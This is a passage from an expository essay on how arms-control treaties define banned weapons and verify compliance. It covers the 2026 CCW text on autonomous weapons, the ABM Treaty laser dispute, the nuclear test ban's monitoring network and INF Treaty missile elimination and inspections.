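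The lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention determine which chemicals a state must routinely declare and open to inspection. The Novichoks were not on them for more than twenty years, so the convention prohibited them as weapons but its routine inspections were not set up to find them. A general purpose criterion automatically extends the law to a new weapon, but inspectors do not know what to look for until somebody identifies it.

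Defining a weapon by purpose also means that the same substance can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a weapon against enemy soldiers. Scharre and Lamberth call this result perverse, though it means that negotiators do not have to abolish tear gas.

Human Rights Watch cites the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions as evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons need not hold back peaceful research. The biological convention promotes the exchange of equipment and knowledge for purposes such as preventing disease, and the preamble to the chemical convention encourages trade. The comparison is legally fair, but outsiders can judge a chemist's purpose partly from the amount he holds. A few grams of a toxin may be for medical research, but several tonnes are not. Quantity is a much poorer guide to the purpose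 of software, since a researcher and an army can each start with one copy.

### By place: Antarctica, space and the seabed

Negotiators can avoid describing a weapon by banning all weapons from a place. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, states may use the continent "for peaceful purposes only" and may not test "any type of weapon" there. An observer who finds a missile battery in Antarctica does not have to decide what kind it is. The rule also applies to weapons nobody had thought of in 1959.

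The treaties on space and the seabed only partly share this advantage. Both name nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so a lawyer has to classify the weapon as well as locate it. A conventional weapon in orbit is legal. So is a nuclear missile that passes through space on its way to a target. In the 1960s the Soviet Union developed one that would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, and the US government said publicly that this did not break the Outer Space Treaty.

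Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on taking weapons into new domains have succeeded only where the boundary was clear and crossing it had little military value. States gave up little by leaving Antarctica unarmed, for example. Such bans are a poor substitute for a ban on development, because a state can still build the weapon and keep it somewhere else.

### By open category: the Soviet proposal of 1975

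In September 1975 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty against weapons of mass destruction that did not yet exist. His letter and draft treaty, circulated as the UN General Assembly's *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (1975), warned that science could now produce weapons even more dangerous than nuclear ones. The parties would promise not to develop or manufacture "new types of weapons of mass destruction or new systems of such weapons". In place of a list of what these included, the draft had a bracketed note, "to be specified through negotiations on the subject".

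The draft was also less open-ended than it looked, because the parties would only negotiate about extending the ban if a new field of weaponry emerged that the agreement did not cover. An unforeseen weapon could therefore remain legal until states agreed otherwise, roughly as it would have without a treaty. The ABM Treaty had similarly left future missile defences based on "other physical principles" to later discussion.

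The draft also did not provide for inspectors. A state that suspected a violation would first consult the accused state and could then complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members held vetoes. The complaint had to include evidence "confirming its validity". It is hard to see how a government could have gathered such evidence about a secret programme to build a weapon that the treaty had not described.

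The UN General Assembly (1975) adopted a resolution on the subject that December, with the Soviet draft attached. It asked the main disarmament committee in Geneva to work out a treaty with expert help, and the committee held informal meetings on it in 1976, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976).

Western governments objected that nobody could define an unidentified weapon or verify its absence, and they preferred a separate agreement for each new weapon once it was identified. Japan's delegate, whom New Zealand quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 37th Meeting* (1976), called a ban on "what are vaguely termed weapons of mass destruction" a peripheral issue that drew attention away from nuclear disarmament. The Soviet Union later gave examples of what it had in mind, such as particle-beam and infrasound weapons,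 but these did not persuade the sceptics.

In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. This open-ended definition is useful for deciding what a committee should discuss, but it is flawed as the basis for a ban on development, because nobody can measure a weapon's destructive effects until someone has built it or come close.

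The two superpowers eventually settled on a narrower goal, and in 1979 they presented a joint outline for a treaty on radiological weapons, meaning weapons that would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. These were easy enough to describe, but the talks stalled and produced no treaty, partly because Sweden and others wanted it to cover attacks on nuclear power stations as well. In the 2020s the General Assembly was still passing periodic resolutions on the Soviet item. They asked the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva committee's successor, to keep the matter under review and recommend talks on specific weapons as states identified them, which is, at least on paper, the approach the West had favoured.

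The same committee did finish a draft treaty in 1976 on another mostly hypothetical weapon, the Environmental Modification Convention. It names a mechanism, the deliberate manipulation of natural processes, and prohibits hostile uses of it that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". New Zealand welcomed the draft in principle but doubted the threshold, and asked why states could not accept a ban without one. Even so, governments could tell from the convention roughly what they were giving up, which they could not do from the Soviet draft of 1975.

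### By function: the autonomous weapons text of 2026

An autonomous weapon system can be an aircraft, a boat or a gun on a post. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the definition depends on what the weapon does and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI. States have argued for more than a decade over which functions count.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems worked on a shared draft from 2024. In December 2025 the group's *Rolling text* (2025) described such a system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system qualified even if a person had set the parameters of the target beforehand, or if people could use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment. The inclusion of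 non-lethal uses eased a long argument over the word "lethal", which, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, China, India, Russia, the United States and several others had insisted on keeping.

The group adopted its final set of elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 contains the definition, which the group calls a "characterisation". Shortly before the adoption the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood it. A machine-made United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, preserves his explanation:

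- The words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph. It does not matter what the designer intended or what the system's main function is, and the group had considered and not adopted wordings based on either.
- A system remains within the definition if people give it only a class of targets and it decides for itself which objects in that class to attack.
- A "specific group of targets" is different. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves picked out, such as a particular formation.

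The last distinction reflects an argument that Israel made during the session. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate said that a human has already made the critical judgement once the people responsible for an attack have chosen the specific target. Israel therefore wanted to delete a reference to the moment of engagement. The argument is reasonable for a missile that arrives a minute later, but less convincing for a weapon that arrives after several hours, when the formation may have surrendered or driven into a town.

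The definition can be broad because it does not by itself prohibit anything. Reaching Critical Will reports that France and other delegations stressed this during the talks. The prohibitions are in a separate part of the text. The July 2026 draft, for example, ruled out any use of these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.

The elements leave several large questions open:

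- **Weapons that target people.** The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defended the July version of paragraph 25 but criticised the draft for not banning these. It proposed to prohibit systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the phrase used for landmines. It was still calling for such a ban in November, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), after states had given the experts two more years to develop an instrument.
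- **Which objects are fair targets.** Earlier drafts had limited the weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and radars. The ICRC wanted this limit back because other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying passengers again by the afternoon.
- **What human control requires.** Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not demand constant direct control. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia said that each state should decide on the forms of control for itself, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.
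- **Exceptions.** The December draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later on. Türkiye's statement indicates that paragraph 25 still leaves room for future understandings.

At the same preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, but Russia, China and Britain all welcomed the agreed report. Getting them to accept one description of the weapon is an achievement, though it was easier because the description committed them to so little. A year earlier, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) had found in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that states were still divided on definitions.

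### Intent or capability

The group defined the weapon by capability, although Scharre and Lamberth advise defining weapons by intent in early bans because negotiators rarely predict correctly how a new technology will develop.

The evidence for preferring definitions based on intent is fairly thin. It rests heavily on the blinding laser protocol, which covers a relatively unattractive weapon. The gas declaration of 1899 also referred to a weapon's object, but it still failed. Much depends on how a text treats weapons with more than one purpose. The gas declaration did not cover a shell with two purposes, whereas the laser protocol applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions.

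Defining a weapon by its capability also avoids the kind of technical detail that Scharre and Lamberth warn against. A 400-gram limit describes one generation of ammunition, but "can select and engage a target" will describe autonomous weapons for as long as anyone builds them. The weakness of this definition is that it is broad. Scharre and Lamberth note that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to states renouncing industrialisation in the late nineteenth century. They recommend narrow rules against particular uses. The 2026 elements could still lead to such rules if later negotiators add specific prohibitions to the general definition.

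### Three weapons, five definitions

Suppose negotiators are considering three weapons. The first is a remotely piloted drone whose operator watches a video feed and orders every shot. The second is the same drone with an autonomous mode, in which it searches an area and attacks any vehicle that matches a stored profile. The third is a ship's missile defence gun, which detects incoming missiles and fires at them automatically because the crew could not react in time. Blanchard and Goussac recount that in 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic pointed to such guns as forerunners of more autonomous weapons.

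The wordings below are illustrations of each method and do not come from any treaty.

| Definition | Piloted drone | Drone with autonomous mode | Missile defence gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device: "armed aircraft without a crew" | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Purpose: "weapons designed to kill people without a human decision" | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered |
| Place: "any weapon inside the demilitarised zone" | Covered inside the zone only | Covered inside the zone only | Covered inside the zone only |
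| Open category: "new types of autonomous weapon, to be specified" | Not covered | Unknown until states agree a list | Probably not covered, since navies have had such guns for decades |
| Function: "capable of selecting and engaging targets without an operator" | Not covered | Covered, even with the mode switched off | Covered |

The device wording would miss an autonomous boat and treats the two drones alike, although the negotiators' only concern is autonomy. The purpose wording does better, but a manufacturer could claim that the drone hunts vehicles and that any deaths inside them are incidental. Only the functional wording reliably separates the two drones, but it also puts the gun in the same category as the autonomous drone, and few navies would accept a ban that took away their defence against missiles.

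A functional definition therefore needs a further rule to separate the weapons it groups together, which the ICRC's two proposals would provide. The gun would stay legal because its target, a missile, is a military objective by nature and has nobody inside. The drone would also be legal, subject to the ordinary law of war, while its stored profile describes a tank, but would become illegal if someone loaded the profile of a person. Without those proposals, a drone that targets people is unlawful only if its use breaks some other rule, such as the one on effects that nobody can anticipate.

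The chair reads paragraph 25 as keeping the autonomous drone in the category even when a commander sends it against one identified formation, because it could have chosen its own targets. He excludes a missile that can only pursue a target someone picked for it. His explanation does not settle whether the category includes the piloted drone if its owner could add the autonomous mode with a software update. If "capable" refers only to the software installed today, the owner can take a drone out of the category by deleting a file. If it also covers what the hardware could do with different software, the category may include a large share of today's remotely piloted armed drones.

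## Choosing which activity to forbid

After negotiators define a weapon, they must decide at which stage between research and use the ban should begin. The earlier it begins, the more warning other states get of a violation, because the offender still has most of the work ahead. But early work happens indoors, where a rival's satellites cannot see it.

Governments rarely want to open their laboratories to inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth note that the openness that would reassure a rival might also expose weaknesses in a state's own forces. Negotiators have therefore tended to look for the earliest step in a weapon's development that outsiders can see without inspections, which for missiles and nuclear weapons is usually testing.

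### Missile defences in 1972

By the late 1960s both superpowers were working on defences against long-range missiles, but they came to think these would not work well and would provoke the other side into building more missiles to overwhelm them. In the ABM Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, they gave up nationwide defence. Each could keep two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, until a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, while the United States dismantled its only site, in North Dakota, because it cost more than its limited protection was worth.

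The treaty limited the deployment of fixed land-based systems but allowed their development and testing at agreed ranges, with no more than 15 test launchers. It banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. A fixed site needs large radars that take years to build, so a satellite would detect a violation long before the defence worked. A mobile system could go from the factory to the field quickly and spread across the country. A ban therefore has to apply earlier when a state needs less time to deploy a finished weapon.

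Neither side tried to ban research, so the question was where research ended and "development" began. In 1972 Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the ban started when a prototype or a "breadboard" model (a rough working version) left the laboratory for field testing. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that neither country could verify what the other did inside its laboratories. Soviet negotiators tacitly accepted this boundary, but nobody wrote it into the treaty. Even the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, an advocacy paper that argues for more freedom to test, interprets the testimony to mean that development begins when testing begins.

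The negotiators also worried that a state might quietly upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles, so the treaty banned testing these "in an ABM mode". The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) record the American delegation's examples of such tests. An interceptor would count if it flew against a target that followed the path of a strategic missile, or climbed higher than any aircraft it might have to shoot down. Another country's radar can measure the target's path and the interceptor's altitude.

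The rules on radars were also concrete. Outside a few permitted roles, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar (one that steers its beam electronically) if its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they would be of little use for directing a defence of the interior. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the Reagan administration declared it a violation in January 1984. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

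### The argument over lasers

The negotiators knew that lasers might replace interceptor missiles. President Nixon instructed his delegation to ban all mobile defences, including future ones, but to protect a secret American programme on land-based lasers. The delegation could not tell the Soviet side which technologies it had in mind, and the Soviet negotiators reasonably asked how anyone could limit devices without specifying them.

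The two sides handled this in the definition. Article II describes an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The American negotiator Raymond Garthoff proposed the word "currently" in December 1971 so that the list would be only an illustration. Under Agreed Statement D, if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles", the parties would discuss specific limits on them and agree those limits by amending the treaty. The State Department (1972) explained, in the analysis it sent with the treaty, that a state could not deploy a new kind of system before such an amendment. It could use new devices only as "adjuncts", which assist the traditional components without replacing them.

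In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that included lasers in space. On 6 October 1985, as Harbour recounts in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts. The argument came from the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, who held that Article II covered only the three components it listed, so the ban on mobile systems did not apply to lasers. If Article II covered more, he said, Statement D would be redundant, because the treaty would already have banned what the statement dealt with. Supporters added that Statement D referred to new systems being "created", which would be odd if nobody was allowed to develop them.

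| System | Traditional reading | Broad reading of 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors, launchers and radars at fixed sites on land | Test at agreed ranges; deploy within the limits | The same |
| The same components at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles | No field testing or deployment | The same |
| Lasers and other new technology at fixed sites on land | Test at agreed ranges; deploy only after an amendment | Test without restriction; deploy only after agreement |
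| Lasers and other new technology in space or otherwise mobile | No field testing or deployment | Test without restriction; deploy only after agreement |

Supporters of the traditional reading can answer Sofaer. Statement D refers to the article on fixed sites. States could lawfully develop and test lasers at those sites, so they could "create" a fixed laser system without breaking any rule. The delegations had also agreed on the statement before they finished that article, so it was not redundant when they wrote it.

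Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, published a series of studies in March 1987 that rejected the broad reading on every count. The strongest evidence came from 1972, when Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, told senators in writing that the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers. Senator James Buckley voted against the treaty for that reason. Sofaer conceded faults in his own review of the Senate record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*.

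The secret record of the negotiations was more open to argument. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, Senator Pete Wilson spent six hours reading it and concluded that American negotiators had sought the narrow reading, failed to get it and then told the Senate they had succeeded. In support of Nunn's side, the record showed that the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed on 15 September 1971 that his wording covered "any type of present or future components". But the record consists largely of American notes, and a senator writing in The New York Review of Books thought that both sides' use of it had "resolved nothing". Nunn still had the better case, because Soviet officials had publicly endorsed the narrow reading before Washington abandoned it.

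The Reagan administration claimed the right to test more freely but in practice kept to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, and in late 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond it. Satellite monitoring played no part in this restraint. The Soviet Union could have detected a laser test in orbit but not prevented it, and its main recourse was to threaten to abandon other agreements.

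Even on the traditional reading, engineers could design experiments that only just complied with the treaty. Zenith Star, a planned test of a powerful laser in space, would have fired at rockets. The Pentagon argued in 1988 that this was not testing in an ABM mode, partly because the rockets would accelerate downwards, while those in a real attack would be climbing. It also argued that the laser turned too slowly to serve as a weapon and that its batteries lasted only half an hour. An outside observer could have seen the rockets but would have had to trust the Pentagon about the batteries. Brent Scowcroft, later the first President Bush's national security adviser, suggested a better standard in 1988: "Would we raise objections if we saw the Soviets conducting the same test?"

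### How the treaty ended

In the 1990s both countries wanted defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the treaty did not precisely separate these from the defences it limited. In 1997 negotiators chose another line that radars could measure, based on the speed and range of the target missile in a test. The target could fly no faster than 5 kilometres per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. Those agreements never took effect. The Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense* later used the same two numbers in a list of useful tests that it said the treaty prevented.

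John Rhinelander, legal adviser to the 1972 delegation, responded to such arguments by saying that the technology lagged behind the policy, so developers did not yet need to break the treaty. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal anyway on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later.

For thirty years neither country deployed a weapon in space against missiles. The treaty deserves some credit, but space lasers were also far from ready. The physicist Ashton Carter studied the SDI test programme for the Reagan administration and found that researchers could address every outstanding scientific question under the traditional reading of the treaty. The line between laboratory and field therefore held when there was little to gain from crossing it, but it never had to restrain a government that had a working space weapon and strongly wanted to deploy it.

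### Multiple warheads

The superpowers had recently missed a chance to set the same limit on a more consequential weapon. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and a small rocket stage that sends each to a different target. The United States, which wanted such missiles partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, first flight-tested them in August 1968. The Soviet Union did not do so until 1973.

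A new MIRV system needs a series of test flights, and each flight releases several objects on separate paths that radars can track, so a ban on flight tests would have been easy to monitor from outside the country. Senator Edward Brooke proposed a mutual halt to the tests in 1969, and the Senate endorsed the proposal by 72 votes to 6 in April 1970.

That month, at the arms talks in Vienna, the American delegation offered to ban testing and deployment but not production, and asked for on-site inspection, which Moscow had consistently refused. The Soviet delegation offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing. Each proposal suited the side that made it. The Americans had already been flight-testing their missiles for twenty months and could have kept making them, while the Soviet engineers still had to catch up. Satellites could not have verified a ban on production. Neither side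 gave way, and the first American MIRVs entered service in June 1970.

Once missiles could carry several warheads, outsiders had no easy way to count Soviet or American warheads, because a satellite can photograph a silo but not the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone. The second strategic arms agreement (SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified) therefore counted every missile as carrying multiple warheads if its type had flown with them. At two Soviet bases in Ukraine, the rule also covered launchers that held single-warhead missiles, because they looked like the launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. Later, under START I, inspectors looked inside the nose cones of missiles chosen at short notice.

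Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the Vienna talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs. Even so, a deal may not have been available, because American commanders wanted the weapon and Moscow had little reason to accept a freeze that left it behind. A ban on flight tests would probably have had to come before August 1968, while neither side had test results.

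### The nuclear test ban

States that join the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 promise not to carry out any nuclear explosion. The treaty does not forbid them to build warheads, but a military is unlikely to trust an advanced design that has never been exploded.

Earlier agreements had banned only the tests that governments thought they could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. By the 1990s seismology had improved enough to make a complete ban plausible.

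The 1996 treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations of four kinds, most of which now operate:

- 170 seismic stations record waves travelling through the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also for gases.

Only radioactive traces show that an explosion was nuclear. Seismic stations immediately recorded North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, which had a yield below one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test.

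The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere, and it can now detect somewhat smaller ones. It can miss much smaller explosions, particularly if a state muffles them in a large underground cavity. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a concealed test in June 2020, which China denied. The head of the treaty's organisation said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but this does not rule out a test too small for it to detect.

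Computer simulation is the other gap in the test ban. American weapons laboratories can check their models against data from more than a thousand past explosions. They also run subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States regards these experiments as lawful. India complained during the negotiations that such methods would let the established nuclear powers go on improving their weapons. The complaint had some merit, because a state with few past tests has little data against which to check a model. The ban is also a weak obstacle to a simple first bomb, since the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without having tested that design. It is a much bigger obstacle to a newcomer that wants a hydrogen bomb small enough for a missile.

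The treaty was still not legally in force in 2026. It requires ratification by 44 named states and lacks it from nine: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand the on-site inspections it provides for.

States have kept to the nuclear test ban surprisingly well. North Korea is the only one known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, most recently in 2017. But in October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

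### Banning use or transfer instead

Negotiators can avoid the problem of hidden laboratories by forbidding only later activities, as the blinding laser protocol does by banning use and transfer. Soldiers, doctors and journalists can report the use of a weapon, but only after it has caused harm.

How well a ban on use alone works depends on what the first use could achieve. If an army broke a ban by blinding a few soldiers, other states would have time to protest or retaliate. But a nationwide missile defence might change the balance between two nuclear powers on the day it was switched on, so a rule against using it would be useless. A ban on development is worth the extra difficulty mainly for weapons that could have such an immediate effect.

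Transfer falls between the two. An arms sale involves a buyer, a shipment and often some advertising, so intelligence services have several chances to notice it. The ABM Treaty forbade each side to give missile defences to other countries, and Agreed Statement G extended this to "technical descriptions or blueprints". Blueprints are much easier to hide in transit than a radar, and a ban on transferring software would mostly face the same difficulty.

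### When the test happens inside a computer

The agreements on missile defences and nuclear explosions relied on restricting physical tests, which engineers could not do without. But the developer of an autonomous weapon can simulate the search for a target and the decision to attack many thousands of times without outsiders seeing anything. States have occasionally forbidden simulation itself, as the 2015 Iran deal did for computer models of nuclear explosive devices, but breaking such a rule produces no outward sign.

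Simulation will not replace field trials altogether. Critics of SDI pointed out that programmers cannot model a battle without knowing what the enemy will do, and few commanders would trust a weapon that had worked only in simulation. Developers will therefore still test autonomous weapons outdoors, but observers may learn little from these trials because a drone that picks its own target flies much like one that takes orders from a pilot. They might learn more from a test in which dozens of drones coordinate while their radio links are jammed, since human pilots could not manage that, but a careful developer would avoid such a conspicuous test.

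Arms control specialists met a version of this problem in the 1980s. SDI engineers were developing infrared sensors that might replace the big radars, and unlike radars, these could operate without giving any sign of it. One proposal was to ban any large infrared sensor from the area during a missile defence test, whatever it was doing. Another was to exchange data on every satellite with a large mirror. Both proposals focused on hardware the forbidden activity required, rather than on the activity itself. The same approach might work for AI where a capability depends on something big enough to notice, which is why some proposals use training compute as the observable sign.

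If a weapon involves no hardware that others can observe, the first violation they can detect may be its deployment or even its use. A ban on development could still constrain governments that follow their lawyers' advice and give whistleblowers a rule to cite, but its parties should not count on early warning of violations.

The table below compares the activities. The warning times are rough estimates, based where possible on the cases above, and assume that somebody is watching.

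| Activity | Observable sign | Who sees it | Warning before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Publications, hiring, budgets | Intelligence services, insiders | Years, but the evidence is ambiguous |
| Simulation | Almost none from outside | Insiders | Possibly years for a nuclear warhead; days or weeks for software |
| Laboratory test of components | Little beyond the building and its purchases | Insiders, or inspectors with access | Months to years |
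| Flight or field test of hardware | Trajectories, radio signals, activity at test ranges | Satellites, radars, ships and aircraft | About two years for American MIRVs |
| Field test of autonomy | A flight that may look piloted | Satellites and sensors see the flight; insiders know the mode | Weeks to months, if anyone recognises it |
| Nuclear explosion | Seismic waves, sound, radioactive particles and gases | The international monitoring network and national sensors | Months to years for a new warhead |
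| Building large fixed installations | Construction sites | Satellites | Years, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar |
| Production | Factories, materials, shipments | Satellites in part; resident inspectors | Months |
| Transfer | Advertisements, cargo, captured weapons; almost nothing for files | Intelligence services, customs officers, journalists | Weeks to months for hardware; none for files |
| Deployment | Bases, launchers, training exercises | Satellites, local observers | None |
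| Software update to a deployed weapon | None from outside | The owner | None |
| Use | Wounds, wreckage, recordings | Victims, soldiers, doctors, journalists | None |

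## Counting and destroying an existing stockpile

Negotiators can name weapons that already exist, as the INF Treaty does by listing missiles by type, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles between 1988 and 1991, according to the narrative in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). Their procedure is still the best-documented example of stockpile elimination.

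### Declaring and checking the numbers

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data when they signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and updated it when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. They listed the missiles, launchers and support equipment at each site, with its coordinates and a diagram of its boundary, and supplied photographs and dimensions of each type. The United States declared 846 missiles and 31 sites, and the Soviet Union 1,846 missiles and 130 sites, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. From then on, a missile could be only at a listed place or in transit between listed places. The owner had to complete each move within 25 days and report it within 48 hours afterwards.

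In July and August 1988 inspectors checked these figures by visiting the declared sites, a step called the baseline inspection. An American team of up to ten people flew to a fixed entry point such as Moscow and waited at least four hours before naming the site it wanted to see. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, and the treaty's inspection protocol barred them from removing missiles in the meantime. Once there, the inspectors had 24 hours to look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. The first American team chose an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in Byelorussia, and finished in about eight hours. Both sides signed a report of what the inspectors had counted.

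Weapons in a stockpile do not always match the official records. At Davis-Monthan air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors found several cruise missile canisters that were 20 inches shorter than the one in the official photograph, and training missiles that differed from one another. Their American escort inferred from their questions that the inspectors suspected an undeclared model. After discussing the training missiles for about an hour, the inspectors noted in their report only that these were not all alike. Another team, in a worse political climate, might have reported a violation.

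Counting missiles by type is enough when a treaty requires all of them to be destroyed. If states may keep some, inspectors must also avoid counting the same missile at two bases. They can do this with a tag, a mark that identifies one item and that nobody can copy or move without leaving evidence. If every legal missile has a tag, finding a single missile without one proves a violation. Under New START, each missile and bomber had its own identifying number. American engineers had developed a tag that was harder to forge, a patch of clear resin full of reflective crystals. Inspectors can photograph the crystals' random pattern and compare it with an earlier photograph.

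### Destroying the missiles

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) sets out the methods. Negotiators designed them so that inspectors could tell what they were watching and nobody could reassemble the pieces.

| Item | Required treatment |
|---|---|
| Pershing II missile | Burn or blow up the rocket stages, then crush, burn or blow up what remains |
| US ground-launched cruise missile | Cut the body in two lengthwise; cut off the wings and tail |
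| SS-20 missile | Blow it up in its canister or burn the stages |
| SS-4 missile (an older Soviet type) | Cut off the engine nozzles; cut the fuel tanks in two |
| SS-20 launcher vehicle | Remove the launching mechanism and cut up its parts; cut at least 0.78 metres off the back of the chassis |
| Fixed shelter for a launcher | Demolish it, dig up or blow up the foundation, and leave the remains visible to satellites for up to six months |

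Workers generally had to cut launchers "at locations that are not assembly joints", because a mechanic could reassemble a vehicle that had only been taken apart. An inspector confirmed the type and number of items beforehand, and both sides signed a record afterward.

The protocol also barred both sides from using the destruction to test weapons. Engineers could not attach measuring instruments to a rocket stage before burning it. In the first six months, each side could dispose of up to 100 of its longer-range missiles by launching them, but it could not use them as targets for interceptors or collect flight data beyond what it needed for safety. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s this way, and the United States launched none.

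The order of destruction mattered too, because neither government wanted to be at a disadvantage halfway through. An SS-20 carried three warheads and a Pershing II carried one, so the treaty limited the total number of warheads that each side's remaining deployed launchers could carry. After 29 months the limit was 171, which for the Soviet Union meant 57 SS-20s. Each side had to destroy its shorter-range missiles within 18 months and the rest within three years. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 about three weeks before the deadline, on 11 May 1991 according to the U.S. State Department and on 12 May according to Harahan.

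The treaty did not require either country to destroy any nuclear warheads. Each country could remove the nuclear device and the guidance equipment before a missile reached the destruction site, so the inspectors watched workers crush an empty nose section.

### Closing the bases and watching a factory

Before a state could close a base under the treaty, it had to remove the missiles, demolish the special structures and end all related activity. The other side could then send inspectors to confirm this. Each side also had a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at sites on the original list, including closed ones. The quota started at 20 and fell to 15 and then 10, allowing each side 185 inspections over 13 years.

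Telling banned missiles from permitted ones was harder. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the permitted, longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same. Both missiles left the factory in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and monitored its exits day and night. They could not go inside, but they could weigh and measure the wagons, X-ray the canisters and look inside eight canisters a year. The X-rays were meant to show the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in an SS-20 and 3.07 metres in an SS-25.

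Inspectors used radiation to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads. An SS-20's three warheads gave a different pattern from an SS-25's single warhead, so inspectors did not have to open the missile.

Soviet officials had raised objections about safety, data storage and operating procedures, and in March 1990 they sent three wagons out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them. The inspectors examined the wagons by hand and had one canister opened. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the factory and agreed on modified procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. Both governments had reason to settle quickly because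 they wanted the treaty to succeed and were negotiating a larger one.

Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II rocket motors. The treaty covered fewer than 3,000 missiles, but American planners initially expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year to verify it.

### Bombers, chemical weapons and landmines

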